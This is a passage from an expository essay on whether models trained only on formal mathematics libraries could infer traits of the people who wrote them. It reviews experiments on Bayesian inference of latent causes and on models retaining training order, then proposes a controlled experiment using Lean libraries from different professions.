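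The map was also much easier to learn than a fact about the makers of a library would be. The positions of the cities determine every answer, so a model that learns them makes better predictions everywhere. In the example with five digit problems, if hypothesis B is right and the favourite is ten, a model that learns this needs about 0.8 bits on average to encode each new base, instead of 3.9. Learning that the makers had ten fingers would not save any more bits. Ordinary training rewards better predictions, so it would push a model to describe the preference but not to interpret it.

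Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, came closer to the problem of inferring a cause. They trained networks of only 4,051 parameters on groups of three meaningless symbols, one standing for a cause and two for its effects. Each could be plus or minus, and the three came in random order. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, seeing one plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is a plus. A second plus effect raises the odds to 16 to 1, while a minus brings them back to even.

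The networks learned to combine evidence in roughly this way. Practice on other sets of symbols also let them do it with a set for which they had never had to predict the cause from both effects. Their errors on that set were about ten times as large as usual, but far smaller than a random baseline's. When the researchers altered the part of a network that seemed to record its belief about the cause, the network's predictions changed as Bayes' rule would require.

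Even a tiny network can therefore learn to reason from effects to a cause without knowing any human language. But in this experiment the cause had its own symbol, which the networks saw repeatedly during training. Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish the causes inside a model from the causes behind its data, and stress that there are general limits to recovering the causes behind the data. The makers' number of fingers is one of these causes, and it never appears in the data. A learner with one library would also have only one group of makers to learn from, so it could not practise on others first.

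### What a model remembers about the order

The order in which a learner receives its data can leave a lasting mark. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings, so nothing in the text showed which set came first. Afterwards, a probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been fitted on. With some extra training, the model itself could output the correct set for a person about 80% of the time.

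The mark persisted even after the researchers shuffled all six sets together and trained the model on them for 30 more passes. The probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the data from the start, accuracy was 50%. Training on an early set again for a while made it look like the most recent, so the mark mostly seems to reflect how recently and how much the model was trained on a set, not when it was first trained on it.

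A model trained on a library from beginning to end might therefore retain some of the library's order. But this would be the order in which the developers fed in the files, which would match the order in which people discovered the mathematics only if the developers had arranged it that way. If they shuffled the theorems, the model could retain only the order that the logical dependencies show.

All the models in this experiment had been trained on ordinary text before it began. The mark lay in much the same direction inside models trained on different data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the shared starting model. They doubt that it would line up across models trained from scratch. A learner trained only on mathematics might still store the order, but a probe made for one such learner might not work on another.

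### A direct test

None of these experiments trained a model only on formal mathematics and then tested it for facts about people. Such an experiment would need libraries made by people who differ in some known way. Researchers can't vary a physical trait like the number of fingers, but they could compare professions, because pure mathematicians and numerical analysts seem to want different things from linear algebra.

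1. Ask 20 teams of each profession to formalize 1,000 theorems of linear algebra in Lean. All the teams start from the same axioms and basic definitions, and none may consult the others or use a language model, which would bring in the tastes of everyone it had read.
2. Replace all names with arbitrary labels, delete the comments, and put the theorems in a random order that respects their dependencies. Store the proofs in the form that the Lean kernel checks, so that habits of typing disappear. Remove numbers that could be dates, like the 1978 in the Olympiad problem.
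3. Have a program build 20 more libraries by choosing provable statements at random, with the same spread of lengths and proof lengths as the human ones.
4. Train a separate network from random parameters on each of the 60 libraries, keeping back some theorems for testing.

Detection can be tested by showing each network pairs of new statements, one that its team wrote and one of equal length that the program chose. If a network trained on a human library predicts the human statement better in clearly more than half of the pairs, it has learned something about the selection, unless the baseline networks, trained on the program's libraries, do equally well. In that case, the human statements are just easier to predict.

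A test of description would use theorems from two teams whose work the network has never seen, one from each profession. If the network has learned the preferences of the people whose theorems it was trained on, it should predict the theorems from their profession better. Humans chose both sets, so learning only what human mathematics has in common would not explain the difference.

Interpretation is the hardest to test, because a network trained only on Lean has no word for "numerical analyst". Researchers could fit a probe to half of the human networks, labeled with each team's profession, and test it on the other 20. By chance, it would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But success would show only that the networks differ in a way that correlates with profession. People would have supplied the interpretation, as with Park's coordinates.

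A stricter test would give every network the same two formal descriptions of possible makers. In one, the makers calculate with numbers they have to round off, and in the other they reason about exact quantities and never calculate. The researchers would not tell the network which description is correct, and would check whether it predicts its own library better after reading the correct one. They would also need decoy texts that use the same definitions without describing any makers, in case the network was only responding to familiar vocabulary. A network that passed would have connected its library to a hypothesis about who wrote it, though the researchers would have supplied the hypothesis.

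It would be useful to run the same tests on a language model trained on human text, since the difference in results would show how much that training contributes. Gangloff's results suggest that such a model would contain information about the canon, and it would certainly contain information about what numerical analysts do.

The size of the experiment depends more on the number of teams than on the number of theorems, because a million theorems from a single community would be only one example of a kind of maker. A negative result would apply only to networks of the size tested. Christiano worried about hiding information because learners keep getting better at working things out. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests with larger networks and see whether the interpretation scores began to rise.
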